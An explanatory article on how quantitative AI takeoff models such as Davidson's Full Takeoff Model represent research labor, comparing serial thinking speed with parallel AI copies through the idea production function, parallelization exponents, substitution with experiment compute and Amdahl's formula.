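# How quantitative AI takeoff models represent serial speed and parallel research labor

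## What is a takeoff model, and where does research labor enter it?

A takeoff model is a set of equations for estimating how fast artificial intelligence (AI) would move from a stated level of automation to a much higher one. Forecasters call that pace takeoff speed and usually give it in years. Takeoff speed matters because AI systems now do part of AI research. If they come to do most of it, each improvement could bring the next one sooner, and a decade of progress might take a year or two. The size of the speedup depends heavily on how much a laboratory gains from suddenly having many more researchers, or much faster ones, with hardly any more chips.

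Modelers define the start and end of a takeoff differently, so two forecasts of a three-year takeoff can describe quite different periods. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, Tom Davidson measured from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that automating the tasks would be profitable and that organizations could do it within a year if they prioritized it. Davidson conceded that 20% is fairly arbitrary, but a single success such as driving might account for 5%, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom measured from a later point, human-level AI, to superintelligence.

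Davidson divided a distance by a speed. The distance is the extra effective compute that developers need to train the more capable AI. Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it, so one arithmetic operation run with 2025 software might count for ten run with 2020 software. The speed is how fast effective compute grows through better software, more computing power per dollar, and more spending. Research labor drives the first two. A model could have AI research speed itself up within months through software, because better software doesn't require building a factory first.

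### An equation from growth economics

Nobody has watched an AI takeoff, so forecasters have no earlier case to extrapolate from. They do have a long record of how research effort turns into better technology, and growth economists have a standard equation for it. Charles Jones introduced it in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), after noticing a mismatch. Many models of the time implied that a larger research effort would make an economy grow faster, and the data from industrialized countries did not fit. Economists have since applied the equation to computing hardware, agriculture and medicine, as Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho recount in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), where they also fit it to software such as the chess engine Stockfish. It is often called the idea production function:

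rate of progress = θ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology. For AI it usually means software efficiency, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues define in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. By their figures, the time needed to train a model to the standard of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. By that measure, A rose 700-fold, doubling about every nine months. The rate of progress on the left is how much A rises per unit of time, and θ (theta) is a constant that sets the units.

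R is the research input, which for now is the number of researchers. It is raised to the power λ (lambda), the parallelization exponent. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. Below 1, it less than doubles it, an effect economists call "stepping on toes". Davidson's companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, illustrates this with the proverb that nine mothers can't make a baby in one month. The effect arises because any number of people can use an idea at once. In an example from Jones, one person's use of an encryption method doesn't stop anyone else from using it. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) uses this property to contrast research with ordinary production. Doubling every input to ordinary goods at least doubles output, because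 the second set of inputs can repeat what the first set does. A second research team can also repeat the first team's work, but a second copy of the same paper is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers therefore help only to the extent that someone can divide the work into different useful pieces and combine the results.

The last factor, A^(1−β), describes how the current software level affects further progress. Earlier discoveries supply tools for later ones, but they also use up the easy finds. The research-difficulty exponent β (beta) represents the net effect. At β = 0, a team of constant size improves software by the same percentage every year. Above 0, that percentage shrinks by a factor of 2^β each time A doubles. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated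 text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

An example shows the effect of both exponents. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and its software efficiency is rising at a pace that would double it in 12 months, with λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5. (These values are illustrative, and estimates of both vary widely.) Hiring another 1,000 researchers multiplies the pace by 2^0.7, about 1.62, so the doubling time drops to 7.4 months. It would have dropped to six if the new researchers never duplicated anyone's work. Once software efficiency has doubled, further progress is harder, so the pace falls by a factor of 2^0.5, about 1.41, and the doubling time rises to 10.4 months. To offset that slowdown, the laboratory would have to multiply its staff by 2^(0.5/0.7), about 1.64, to nearly 3,300 people, and then multiply it by the same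 factor after the next doubling.

These papers sometimes use the same letter for different quantities. In *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the economy from the research group Epoch AI, φ stands for β. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), φ stands for 1 − β. A value of φ = 0.4 therefore means β = 0.4 in *GATE* but β = 0.6 in Whitfill and Wu. *GATE* also measures research input in dollars of research spending, while others count researchers. From here on, λ and β keep the meanings given above, whatever letters the original papers use.

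### The feedback loop

So far the researchers have been people, and a laboratory gets more of them by hiring. It gets AI researchers by running copies of a model on chips. Whitfill and Wu calculate the number of AI researchers by dividing the effective compute available for running AI by the compute that one AI researcher needs. Suppose a laboratory's chips can run 10,000 AI researchers. If those researchers double the efficiency of the software, the same chips can run 20,000, who then improve the software further.

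Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put this into the equation by making research labor proportional to the level of software. If other research inputs are ignored, R rises in proportion to A, and the right-hand side becomes a constant times A^λ × A^(1−β). Progress then speeds up only if λ exceeds β. In the laboratory above, each doubling of software required 1.64 times as many researchers to maintain the pace. The loop supplies twice as many, so each doubling leaves the pace about 15% higher than before. If β is 0.9 instead, each doubling requires 2.44 times as many researchers. The loop still supplies only twice as many, so the pace falls by about 13% with each doubling. Many authors call the ratio λ/β the returns to research and write it as r, so progress speeds up when r exceeds 1.

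If the feedback loop is strong enough, it produces a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates self-sustainingly through better software alone, with the stock of chips held fixed. Tadepalli's definition also holds the number of human researchers fixed and requires the growth rate to keep rising as technology advances. Under this definition, a laboratory that switched on a million AI researchers, jumped to five times its old pace and then slowed down would not have had an explosion, despite the large speedup.

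The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that once a machine could design better machines, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues argue that it may not, because ideas get harder to find and other inputs can hold back the feedback loop. They model AI development as a network of linked quantities, where the strength of a link is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. A loop's strength is the product of the strengths of its links, so one weak link weakens the whole loop. The strengths of separate loops are added together. In the simplest case, software affects its own progress directly, with strength 1 − β, and through the AI researchers it makes possible, with strength λ. Acceleration requires the sum to exceed 1, which means λ > β. Economic models such as *GATE* contain further loops, in which AI raises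 output and the output pays for more chips. These loops are slower, and a software intelligence explosion excludes them by definition.

A single number is a crude way to represent all research labor. As Tadepalli points out, the standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If that is wrong, the number of copies of an AI system is of little use to a forecaster until the system can do the work at all. The simple loop is best read as describing what happens after AI can replace human researchers.

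### Speed, numbers and experiments

More research labor can mean more parallel labor or higher serial speed. Parallel labor is the number of researchers, human or AI, working at the same time. Serial speed is how fast each of them works, as a multiple of normal human speed. Davidson and Houlden's scenario begins when a company can replace every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Multiplying the two gives 900 researchers' worth of work for each person replaced. But λ is a penalty for working in parallel, so 30 fast researchers and 900 ordinary ones may not be equally productive.

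The third quantity is experiment compute, the computing power researchers use to test ideas. Laboratories also need chips to train the final model and to run the AI researchers themselves, and papers may use "compute" to mean any of these. Tadepalli's model includes only the chips that run AI researchers, so it cannot show whether a shortage of experiments would stop an explosion. A model can hold experiment compute fixed while the supply of researchers grows a thousandfold.

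How much that matters depends on how well thinking can replace testing. Whitfill and Wu lay out both possibilities. Researchers with more time to think might design experiments better, choose among them more carefully and run smaller ones. On the other hand, ideas may eventually need a large and expensive trial however good the thinking behind them. Economists describe the range between these positions with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function, which blends labor L and experiment compute E into a single research input:

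R = [γ × E^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight γ (gamma) sets the relative importance of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input replaces the other. Some authors report ρ (rho) instead, which is negative exactly when σ is below 1.

Suppose both inputs have equal weight and start at 1, and experiment compute stays there while labor grows. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes. At σ = 2, ten times the labor raises the research input to 4.3, a hundred times raises it to 30, and it keeps growing as long as labor does. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements. At σ = 0.5, ten times the labor raises the research input to 1.8, a hundred times raises it to 1.98, and no amount of labor can raise it above 2. If λ is also 0.7, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would make progress only 2^0.7, or about 1.6, times as fast as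 before. At σ = 1, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case, ten times the labor raises the research input to 3.2. There is no ceiling, but each further multiple of labor raises the research input by less than it would if labor were the only input.

The models differ in where they apply λ and in what σ describes, and both differences affect how their numbers compare. Whitfill and Wu, like Davidson and Houlden, apply λ to the combination of labor and compute, so the parallelization penalty affects extra chips as well as extra researchers. The AI Futures Model, a forecasting model from 2025, applies the exponent only to coding labor, before combining it with compute. Whitfill and Wu use σ to describe substitution between labor and experiment compute, whereas Tadepalli uses it for substitution between the different tasks that make up research, some of which only humans can do. In Tadepalli's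 paper, a low σ therefore means that unautomated tasks hold back research as a whole, whether or not chips for experiments are scarce.

### The main models

- The Full Takeoff Model (2023), Davidson's simulation of the whole economy, has three CES functions, which *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out: one for goods and services, one for hardware research and one for software research.
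- *GATE* (March 2025) links investment in AI to the automation of work and to economic output.
- Daniel Eth and Davidson (2025), in work for the research group Forethought, asked whether full automation of AI research would set off a software intelligence explosion.
- Davidson and Houlden (August 2025), also for Forethought, simulated how fast such an explosion would go and how far.
- Whitfill and Wu (August 2025) used data on AI companies' staff and computing power to estimate σ.
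- The AI Futures Model (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, treats coding, experiments and research taste (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments) as separate parts of research.
- Trammell (July 2026) added a limit on how much research effort a field can absorb at once.
- Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) expressed the conditions for acceleration as strengths of feedback loops that AI companies could measure.
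- Tadepalli (October 2026) separated the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it gets out of each chip.

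## Why might one researcher working ten times faster beat ten researchers?

Ten researchers can work on ten things at once, but none of them can build on a result that a colleague hasn't reached yet. One researcher working ten times faster can finish each step before starting the next. In the idea production function, ten researchers at normal speed make 10^λ times the progress of one, or about five times at λ = 0.7. The fast researcher makes ten times the progress, provided nothing else in the laboratory delays the work. Matching that would take about 27 researchers at normal speed if λ = 0.7, and 100 if λ = 0.5.

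### What the exponent covers

Jones (1995) used the exponent to represent duplicated work. Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, describe two ways this happens. Two researchers may make the same improvement to inkjet printing without knowing about each other, or several companies may knowingly race to patent a faster computer chip because only the first one gets the patent. In their model, each company expects twice the research to yield twice as many designs, but its extra effort makes everyone else's slightly less productive, so the loss appears only across the whole economy.

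Takeoff modelers use the same exponent, λ, for research inside one AI laboratory, where the causes of diminishing returns to adding researchers are partly different. Colleagues don't race each other for patents, and a manager can notice that two teams are running the same experiment. But a growing laboratory has other problems, which modelers also use λ to represent.

One reason is that ten researchers have to coordinate. A group of 10 people contains 45 pairs who might need to talk to each other, and a group of 100 contains 4,950. Brooks's law, from Fred Brooks's 1975 book, is that adding people to a late software project makes it later. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on how much human effort remains in AI-assisted work, attributes this to communication overhead that grows with the square of the number of people.

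Hiring is another reason. A company that takes the best applicants first has to settle for weaker ones as it grows, so doubling the staff less than doubles the talent, even if nobody duplicates work.

Finally, some steps have to wait for earlier ones. For example, a team has to see which problems a training run exposes before it can fix them. A project made up of ten such steps, each lasting a month, takes ten months whether the laboratory assigns one team to it or fifty.

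Combining these causes into one number is convenient when the researchers are human, because the causes tend to occur together. They can occur separately when the researchers are AIs, because the thousandth copy of a model is as able as the first but may have the same ideas.

### Why speed gets no exponent

Imagine filming a laboratory for a year and playing the film at double speed. The same people have the same ideas in the same order. They duplicate the same experiments and sit through the same meetings, and they reach December's results by the end of June. Every inefficiency that λ represents is still there, but none of them has got worse. If everything in the laboratory runs s times faster, progress is therefore exactly s times faster:

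rate of progress = s × θ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

Multiplying the staff by N instead replaces R with N × R, which multiplies progress by only N^λ. So N^λ is the serial-equivalent speedup, the factor by which every researcher would have to speed up to help as much as having N times as many researchers. Here "everything" includes the chips that run the experiments, which is a big assumption.

The distinction matters greatly in Davidson and Houlden's scenario, which has 30 AI systems per human researcher, each working 30 times as fast. A modeler can treat them as 900 ordinary researchers and apply the exponent to all 900, or apply the exponent only to the 30 copies and then multiply the result by 30 for speed.

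| λ | Speed inside the exponent: (30 × 30)^λ | Speed outside it: 30^λ × 30 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 117 | 324 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 164 | 5.5 |
| 0.4 | 15 | 117 | 7.7 |

Both columns describe the same AI systems. Their ratio is 30^(1−λ), so whether speed goes inside or outside the exponent matters more when the parallelization penalty is heavier. In this scenario, moving speed outside the exponent raises the estimate by as much as cutting λ from 0.7 to 0.4 lowers it, which is why 117 appears twice. Two forecasters who treat speed differently could therefore disagree sharply about λ and still project the same pace.

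Modelers can easily put speed inside the exponent by accident. Whitfill and Wu measure AI labor in computing power, so they count one copy at 30 times normal speed the same as 30 copies at normal speed, since both use roughly the same amount. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a study of how society might handle very rapid technological progress, uses λ = 3/4 and expresses AI's contribution as growth in the number of "effective researchers". If some of that growth comes from faster thinking, the exponent shrinks that part too, and doubling speed counts as only a 1.68-fold increase.

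Penalizing speed has some merit as a crude correction, because some of what fast researchers depend on will keep its old pace, so they won't get everything s times faster. But λ then determines the size of the correction, and λ has no particular connection to how long researchers spend waiting.

### When fast researchers have to wait

In 2013, ten years before the Full Takeoff Model, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the twenty-first century differs from the eleventh mostly because of a long series of discoveries that had to come one after another. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine. Intel had not doubled its research staff to bring out new chips twice as fast, and Yudkowsky inferred that the company expected its most valuable discoveries to depend on ones its researchers were still making. Science in general seemed to him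 to gain far more from an extra decade than from extra scientists. Vastly more scientists worked from 1970 to 2010 than from 1930 to 1970, yet he could not see that more had changed in the later period.

That last observation is an impression, as Yudkowsky admitted, and it doesn't isolate how much efficiency is lost by working in parallel. Research problems may have become harder at about the rate that science added people, which would be an effect of β. Yudkowsky also suspected that human institutions caused much of the trouble, in which case AI researchers might avoid it.

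Yudkowsky did not think speed would help everywhere. Doubling the speed of every astronomer would do little for astronomy, because telescope time is scarce. He proposed testing what holds a field back by checking whether its laboratories close at night. If they do, the scientists' need for sleep limits progress more than the equipment does. Observatories and particle accelerators, by contrast, schedule every minute. By this test, AI research looks rather like astronomy, since AI companies keep their chips busy all night.

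Computer scientists have a standard formula for a process that speeds up only in part. Gene Amdahl proposed it in 1967 for programs that run on many processors, and *The Novelty Bottleneck* applies it to AI agents, with the work that needs fresh human thought as the part that stays slow. The same arithmetic works for faster researchers. If a fraction f of the elapsed time cannot get any shorter, and the rest goes s times faster, then

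speedup = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and for 20 of them the researchers can only wait for training runs to finish, so f is 0.2. Researchers who are 30 times as fast do the other 80 days of work in 2.7 days, so the project takes 22.7 days and the speedup is about 4.4. Infinitely fast researchers would still need 20 days, a speedup of five. Cutting the wait from 20 days to five would help far more than making the researchers even faster, because the project would then take under eight days.

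Whether one researcher working ten times faster beats ten ordinary researchers depends on λ and on how much of the elapsed time is fixed. At λ = 0.7, ten researchers are worth a fivefold speedup, so the fast researcher does better only if less than about 11% of the elapsed time is fixed. The threshold rises to 24% at λ = 0.5 and 33% at λ = 0.4, because adding researchers helps less when λ is lower.

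The value of f should include only the waits in chains of training runs where each run depends on the last. Adding up the hours of all training runs would overstate it, because researchers can plan the next run or work on another project while the current one finishes. John Gustafson made a similar point about computers in 1988, arguing that people use extra processors to take on more work in the same time as well as to finish a given job sooner. Overlapping projects raises a laboratory's total output, but it does not shorten chains of dependent runs.

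Amdahl's formula also fits cases where AI automates only part of the work. A commenter on Davidson's 2023 report gave the example of AI that takes over coding, which might be half of the research cycle. If coding becomes nearly instant, the same researchers work about twice as fast. No parallelization penalty applies, because the number of people working at once hasn't changed. Modeling the change as a doubling of staff would therefore understate the gain.

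### The slow-corporations argument

No laboratory yet runs entirely on fast AI researchers, so no one can directly observe how much they would help. Greenblatt and Lifland (2025), in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, instead ask how much a company would lose if its researchers were slower and fewer. They compare three imaginary companies, each with the same total amount of computing on H100s, a type of Nvidia chip used for AI.

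| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Median at a leading AI company | Typical of a leading AI company after rapid hiring | Equal to the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

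NormalCorp is a near-future AI company. AutomatedCorp represents the same company after AI has taken over its research, and its 50 years stand for one calendar year of work by AI systems that are 50 times as fast as people. (That figure isn't all thinking speed. A factor of three comes from working around the clock, and some of the rest comes from better coordination.)

Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. AutomatedCorp improves on NormalCorp by at least as much as NormalCorp improves on SlowCorp, so it should progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and Greenblatt's best guess is 20 times. Anyone who thinks that SlowCorp would be crippled but AutomatedCorp would barely beat NormalCorp has to explain why extra labor should stop helping at about the speed and number of today's human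 researchers. Greenblatt and Lifland imagine aliens who are 50 times slower than humans. An ordinary human company would look to them much as AutomatedCorp looks to us, and they would be wrong to conclude that faster researchers couldn't do much.

These guesses are much lower than the labor terms alone would give. Greenblatt and Lifland allow for a parallelization penalty that increases with company size, with an exponent of about 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 employees and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000. Each of these increases in headcount then gives about a threefold speedup. Multiplying that by 50 for speed gives roughly 160, before any allowance for better researchers, while Greenblatt's best guess is 20. Most of the gap presumably reflects the fixed supply of computing, but the argument includes no derivation of it.

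The comparison is not perfectly symmetrical, and the post concedes some of the differences. People need time to get started on research, so going from a year to a week probably hurts more than going from a year to 50 years helps. SlowCorp also loses its star researchers, whereas AutomatedCorp gains more people at the level of NormalCorp's best. If a few stars produce most of the good ideas, losing them matters more than adding more people like them.

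Another possible asymmetry comes from how companies balance their spending. A farm with the right amounts of land and water would grow far less wheat with a hundredth of the water, but little more with a hundred times as much. NormalCorp might likewise have about as many researchers as its chips can support. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this matters much. The computing power available to AI researchers had grown more than ten-million-fold in the roughly 12 years since AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the deep learning boom, and more of it had remained useful throughout. Also, companies can't buy employees who think 50 times faster at any price, so there is no reason to suppose they already have as much speed as they could use.

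A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* objected that no one today would know how to use SlowCorp's 625,000 chips per researcher, because AI companies have developed their methods around the present ratio of people to chips. A company that had always had few, slow researchers and a huge number of chips would have automated much of its experimentation long ago. SlowCorp should therefore do badly partly because its methods don't suit it, while AutomatedCorp would have plenty of labor to adapt its methods. When the commenter tried to imagine a SlowCorp that had developed under its own constraints, they had no intuition left about its progress. This undermines the tenfold guess, but the commenter gave no other number. Anyone who thinks faster labor would stop helping at today's human level still needs to give a reason.

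Another commenter accepted the basic argument but thought a tenfold speedup was more likely than a 20-fold one, because managing research gets harder with scale and 1,000 AI research groups might produce the same 20 insights 50 times over. Greenblatt replied that even with a harsh exponent of 0.4 on the number of workers, having 50 times as many would be equivalent to working about five times faster (50^0.4 is 4.8), and that AutomatedCorp's workers are also 50 times faster. Most of AutomatedCorp's advantage comes from this speed, so duplicated insights can't remove it.

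Waiting can reduce the advantage of speed. By Amdahl's formula, if just 8% of the elapsed time is fixed, researchers who are 50 times faster make only about ten times the progress. The post asks readers to set aside anything that depends on how long training runs take, but one commenter found that impossible, because using ten times as many chips doesn't generally make a run finish ten times sooner. Another commenter suggested settling the question with simple models of research as a tree of dependent steps. Extra workers have little to do in a deep, narrow tree, but they can find ways around a slow step in a wide one. Greenblatt expected to learn more from how AI companies already divide up their research, and from economists' estimates of the exponent.

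### Would AI copies get in each other's way less?

Most evidence about λ comes from human researchers, and the parallelization penalty could be lighter for AI. Davidson gave two reasons in an exchange with a reviewer who thought the penalty in the Full Takeoff Model was too light. First, salaries rise when a field's funding grows sharply, so doubling the budget buys less than twice as many researchers. In data on research spending, this looks like a parallelization penalty, even though it isn't caused by researchers getting in each other's way. Second, the average quality of researchers tends to fall as a field expands, which wouldn't happen with copies of the same AI system.

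Davidson added that a laboratory facing a heavy penalty could run fewer copies at higher speed. Suppose its chips can do the work of 900 ordinary researchers, and λ is 0.7. Running 900 copies at normal speed multiplies progress by 117, running 30 copies at 30 times normal speed multiplies it by 324, and running nine copies at 100 times normal speed multiplies it by about 466. In practice, cutting the number of copies 30-fold would raise their speed by less than 30-fold, because chips run AI systems more efficiently at lower speeds, as Greenblatt and Lifland mention. A heavier penalty increases the gain from choosing speed over numbers, but it still lowers the total. If λ drops from 0.7 to 0.4, the multiplier for the 30 fast copies falls from 324 to 117. The equation therefore doesn't support Davidson's conclusion that a heavy penalty would increase the boost from advanced AI.

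AI systems might also coordinate better than people do. Yudkowsky's example was a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov, the world champion, and a "World Team" of more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted online on a typical move. They played far better together than any of them could have alone, but Kasparov won after four months. Yudkowsky noted that a team of AI systems could have copied its best player's skill into every other member, whereas people have to explain things in words. The game is weaker evidence than it first seemed, since Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the other side's discussions.

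However, copies of one AI model may all have the same ideas. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, an economics paper on parallel research, explains when parallel attempts are wasteful. Because no one knows in advance which project will succeed, it makes sense to fund several attempts at an important problem, provided that they are likely to fail for different reasons. When similar scientists choose similar projects, the projects succeed or fail together, and a society that funds all of them gets the same discovery several times. Copies of one AI model are about as similar as researchers can be. Greenblatt and Lifland acknowledge that AI researchers who each match the best humans could still do worse as a group because they lack variety, but they assume that AutomatedCorp has solved this problem.

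A little experimental evidence comes from *AgentRxiv* (2025), which introduced a server where AI agents share research papers and compared one automated laboratory with three working in parallel. The single laboratory took 50.6 hours and $92 to write 40 papers. The three together cost about $280 and wrote 40 papers each, so the cost per paper hardly changed. They reached given levels of accuracy sooner, but some of their work was redundant and they used more computing for the progress they made. Three laboratories are too few to estimate an exponent, and the result doesn't show how much of the overlap arose because the agents thought alike and how much because nobody had divided up the work.

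A laboratory could reduce the overlap by giving its copies different assignments or training them differently, but only while there are enough separate problems to hand out. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a growing population of AI researchers might take the most easily divided tasks first, leaving each new group of copies with work that is harder to do in parallel.

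## How do compute-centric models treat research labor?

A compute-centric model assumes that, with the algorithms of 2020, some amount of computing power, however enormous, would have been enough to train AI that can do any cognitive task. Better algorithms reduce the amount needed, better chips make it cheaper, and researchers matter because they produce both. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "Bio Anchors" report, a forecast of this kind, leaves researchers out and assumes that algorithms and hardware improve at steady rates. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) makes both rates depend on research effort and includes a period when AI can do part of the research but not all of it.

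The result was the Full Takeoff Model. Epoch AI wrote the code and, in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, introduced a website where readers can change the parameters. At each time step, the program calculates how capable the best AI is, how much research people and AI do in total, and how much software and chips improve as a result. These improvements feed into the next step.

### From training compute to automated tasks

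The first calculation gives the effective compute of the largest training run:

effective compute = software efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent

Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates add. Effective compute determines what share of cognitive tasks AI can do. Davidson's best guess was that, with 2020 algorithms, training AI to do every task would take 10^36 operations, and training it to do 20% of them would take 10^32. The program interpolates between these points, which are a factor of 10,000 apart, though Davidson thought any factor from 10 to 100 million was plausible. Research tasks need slightly less training compute than tasks in the economy generally, so by the time AI can automate 20% of the economy's tasks, it might already have automated 40% of AI research.

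Automating a task requires both an AI that can do it and enough chips to run that AI. The longer *Takeoff speeds report* gives the example that if people write a billion emails a day, AI has automated the job only when it can write more than a billion equally useful ones a day. Chips rarely limit automation in the simulation. With the best-guess settings, the world could run about 10 trillion human-level AIs by the time anyone had trained the first one, while only tens of thousands of people work on the software of leading AI systems. With that much labor available, the discount on extra labor and the supply of other inputs matter a great deal.

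The model also lets developers trade quantity for ability. An AI system often does better if it can think for longer or try many answers and pick the best, so a laboratory can make up for a training run that is too small by using more compute to run the trained system. In Davidson's example, developers train a system with a hundredth of the compute that full human-level ability requires. Their chips could run 100 billion human-level AIs if such AIs existed. By running the weaker system for longer on each problem, the developers might get the output of one billion human-level AIs. Including this trade-off made the best-guess date for full automation about five years earlier.

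### From automated tasks to research input

The Full Takeoff Model treats research as a large set of tasks that substitute poorly for one another. The default is ρ = −0.5, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.67. When AI takes over a share x of the tasks, the people who used to do them move to the remaining ones. If AI only keeps pace with them, research input rises by a factor of 1/(1 − x). If AI labor on the automated tasks is unlimited, the input rises further, up to

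1/(1 − x)^(1 + 1/(−ρ)), which is 1/(1 − x)^3 at ρ = −0.5

When half the tasks are automated, the factor is therefore between two and eight. The model then applies the parallelization exponent, 0.7 by default, which reduces the effect on the pace of progress.

| Share of research tasks automated | Increase in research input | Increase in the pace of progress, at λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 to 2 times | 1.2 to 1.6 times |
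| 40% | 1.7 to 4.6 times | 1.4 to 2.9 times |
| 50% | 2 to 8 times | 1.6 to 4.3 times |
| 75% | 4 to 64 times | 2.6 to 18 times |

These figures don't account for shortages of equipment or of computing power for experiments. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson's own guesses were speedups of about 1.3 with 20% of the research automated and about 1.8 with 40%, both toward the lower end of the table's ranges.

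Human effort grows at the same time. The simulation has a "wake-up" point, set at 6% of tasks automated in the general economy, after which investors take AI's potential seriously. Human labor in software research then grows by 25% a year instead of 20%, and in hardware research by 17% instead of 4%. The human and AI contributions multiply, so if hiring and automation each double the research input, the total quadruples.

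The third ingredient is the equipment or computing power that human and AI labor can't replace. For the economy as a whole, Davidson assigned a fixed share of tasks to machines and equipment. Neither people nor AIs can do these tasks, so without more equipment, even an unlimited supply of AI workers would raise output only about sixfold. Hardware research has the same structure but a much higher limit, about a hundredfold, which Davidson called a "wild guess". In software research, computing power for experiments takes the place of equipment.

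The program measures experiment compute in physical computing power but AI labor in effective compute. Each software improvement therefore adds AI researchers but no experiment compute, which makes experiments scarcer relative to labor.

The program has no separate term for thinking speed. It measures AI labor by the effective compute that runs it, so its exponent of 0.7 discounts faster thinking as heavily as running more copies.

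Davidson does mention speed when discussing what happens after full automation. Software efficiency was already doubling about once a year, and human-level AI would provide more than ten times as much research labor, without needing sleep and possibly thinking much faster than people. Davidson concluded that the next doubling might take a month or less. But with an exponent of 0.7, ten times the labor makes progress only five times as fast, which would shorten a one-year doubling to about 2.4 months. Shortening it to one month takes about 35 times the labor. A tenfold increase in speed with no discount would shorten it to 1.2 months, provided that experiments kept up. The one-month figure therefore requires either far more than ten times the labor or an added benefit from speed that isn't in the equations.

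### How research input becomes better technology

The program raises the research input R to the power 0.7 and adds the result to a running total, Q. Technology then depends on the total:

rate of increase of Q = R^0.7

software efficiency ∝ Q^k

Hardware has its own total and its own k. This setup is another form of the idea production function. Software efficiency grows at a rate of k × R^0.7 / Q. Since Q rises with efficiency, the same research effort yields a smaller percentage gain as software improves. In the earlier notation, λ is 0.7 and β is 1/k.

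Davidson estimated the returns to research spending by comparing past spending with past progress. Each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research coincided with about five doublings of computing power per dollar. For software, each doubling coincided with about 1.25 doublings of efficiency, though Davidson called the spending data "shaky".

If spending grows steadily, raising it to the power 0.7 makes the running total grow only 70% as fast, so k has to be about 1.8 to reproduce 1.25 doublings of software per doubling of spending. It is easy to set k to 1.25 by mistake, but that applies the parallelization penalty twice and gives 0.875 doublings instead. The difference matters because a software intelligence explosion requires a value above 1.

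With a running total, new money also takes a while to have its full effect. Davidson expected annual spending on hardware research to grow by 17% a year after the wake-up. With five doublings of computing power per dollar for each doubling of cumulative research, computing power per dollar would eventually double about every ten months. But a few years of faster growth add little to the decades of hardware research already accumulated. When annual spending growth jumps from 5% to 17%, the cumulative total takes about eight years to reach 10% annual growth. In the early years after the wake-up, computing power per dollar still doubles only about every three years.

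### What is the 0.7 supposed to cover?

Davidson uses an exponent below 1 because researchers duplicate work and research is difficult to divide up. The website cites a 2020 study of machine-learning research by Tamay Besiroglu for the value of 0.7. A reviewer who checked the citation found much lower estimates, between 0.02 and 0.13 from Besiroglu's own data and about 0.2 from another paper that Besiroglu quoted for contrast. Davidson ranked the exponent third among the model's parameters by effect on takeoff speed, behind the two that set how much training compute it takes to automate tasks.

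In the discussion of the review, a commenter noticed that the parameter's name doesn't match the formula. The website describes a penalty on "concurrent R&D efforts", which sounds like a penalty for having many people work at once. But the formula applies the exponent to the whole research input, after combining human labor, AI labor and experiment compute. It therefore also discounts improvements that involve no extra parallel work. In the earlier example of AI that takes over coding, the same researchers work twice as fast, but the modeled speedup is only 1.6-fold. The result would be the same if every researcher and every chip ran at double speed.

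Davidson's argument to the reviewer about rising salaries and weaker recruits, described earlier, is a fair reason to use a higher exponent for AI than the data suggest. It also partly supports the commenter's point, because if rising salaries lower the exponent that economists estimate, then the exponent covers more than the inefficiency of working in parallel. The reply doesn't explain why the model should discount faster researchers or additional chips at the same rate as additional people.

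The reviewer wanted the penalty to also cover competing companies and rival countries pursuing the same invention, and inexperienced investors funding hopeless projects. The commenter answered that most research fields have secretive competitors and ill-informed investors, so these would justify a heavier penalty for AI only if AI were worse than average. The reviewer replied that a boom attracts more investors who know nothing about the technology, and the commenter accepted this but doubted that it would change the forecast much. There is no particular reason for one exponent to describe both how well the world spends its research money, which these arguments are about, and whether the thousandth researcher at a laboratory repeats the work of the first.

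### Research measured in dollars

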